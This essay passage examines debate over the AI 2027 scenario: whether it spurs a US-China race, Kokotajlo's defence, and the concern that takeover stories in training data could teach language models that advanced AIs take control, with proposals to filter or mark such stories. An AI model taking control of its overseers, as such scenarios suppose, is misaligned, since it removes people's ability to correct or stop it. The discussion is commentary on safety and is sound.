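Marcus also says that texts such as AI 2027 are practically marketing materials for OpenAI and Anthropic. Investors who believe that superintelligence is close will give the companies more money, which may bring it closer. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China #3*, a podcast episode on US-China relations, lists AI 2027 among scenarios that "hyperstition the race". A hyperstition is an idea that becomes true because people believe it and act on it.

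Kokotajlo said that this "does keep me up at night a bit". He expected AI companies to use the scenario to raise money and to justify cutting corners on safety by pointing to China or a less careful competitor. In his defence, he said the companies would find another excuse if AI 2027 didn't exist. He also compared staying silent about the danger to sitting in a bus heading for a cliff and telling nobody, in case the driver hears and accelerates.

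His first argument is in slight tension with his hopes for the scenario, because he thinks the scenario can make the public steer away from the danger but can hardly influence a company. Both could still be true, since the companies already had strong financial reasons to go faster and one more text would change little for them, while many members of the public had never thought about the subject. The argument is weaker for governments. Officials in Washington and Beijing may not have decided to race, and a vivid story in which the other side steals a model and catches up gives each of them a reason to do so.

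Vance's case can't settle the matter, because he was worried about China before the scenario existed. Researchers would have to look for documents that cite AI 2027 as a reason to move faster, such as a pitch to investors or a ministry's paper, and then ask whether the author had wanted to do so anyway. The second step is difficult, and Kokotajlo's defence depends on it.

Sun also asked him about a different route, through the AI systems themselves. Companies train language models on enormous amounts of internet text, which now includes AI 2027, so a model might learn from it that advanced AIs take control. Kokotajlo was much less worried about this. He compared it to finding raccoons in the machinery of a moon rocket. The engineers should take them out, but the astronauts still shouldn't board. If a few stories in the training data can make an AI dangerous, its developers understand it so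 poorly that something else would probably go wrong.

This is a good reason to distrust such a developer, but it doesn't show that the stories are harmless. Training on them could still make a badly built AI system more likely to fail. Kokotajlo accepts that developers should remove AI 2027 from the training data, and doing the same with failure stories would be an easy precaution. Writers could mark their stories so that developers can find and exclude them, although companies would be free to ignore the mark.

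Another remedy is to write more scenarios, including some in which things go better. Kokotajlo's team held a contest for alternative scenarios and got only about 15 entries, most of them poor. In one, the Pope gave a speech and the world then moved to global government. Kokotajlo would especially like optimists to explain in detail how companies will make AI safe and who will decide what the AI values.

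The sequel sets out the team's preferred path, "Plan A", an international agreement to delay superintelligence until 2040. Axios reports that the team wants to slow research, force AI companies to be more open, and spread power among more companies and countries. If publishing a scenario does make it more likely, this one is safer to publish than the first.

But a hopeful story also has to be believable, and Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41* finds the idea of such a deal between the United States and China so absurd that it doubts the rest of the scenario. The authors have also put a year in the scenario's title again. Officials who see only "AI 2040" may take it for the team's latest prediction, when the authors actually want governments to hold superintelligence back until 2040.
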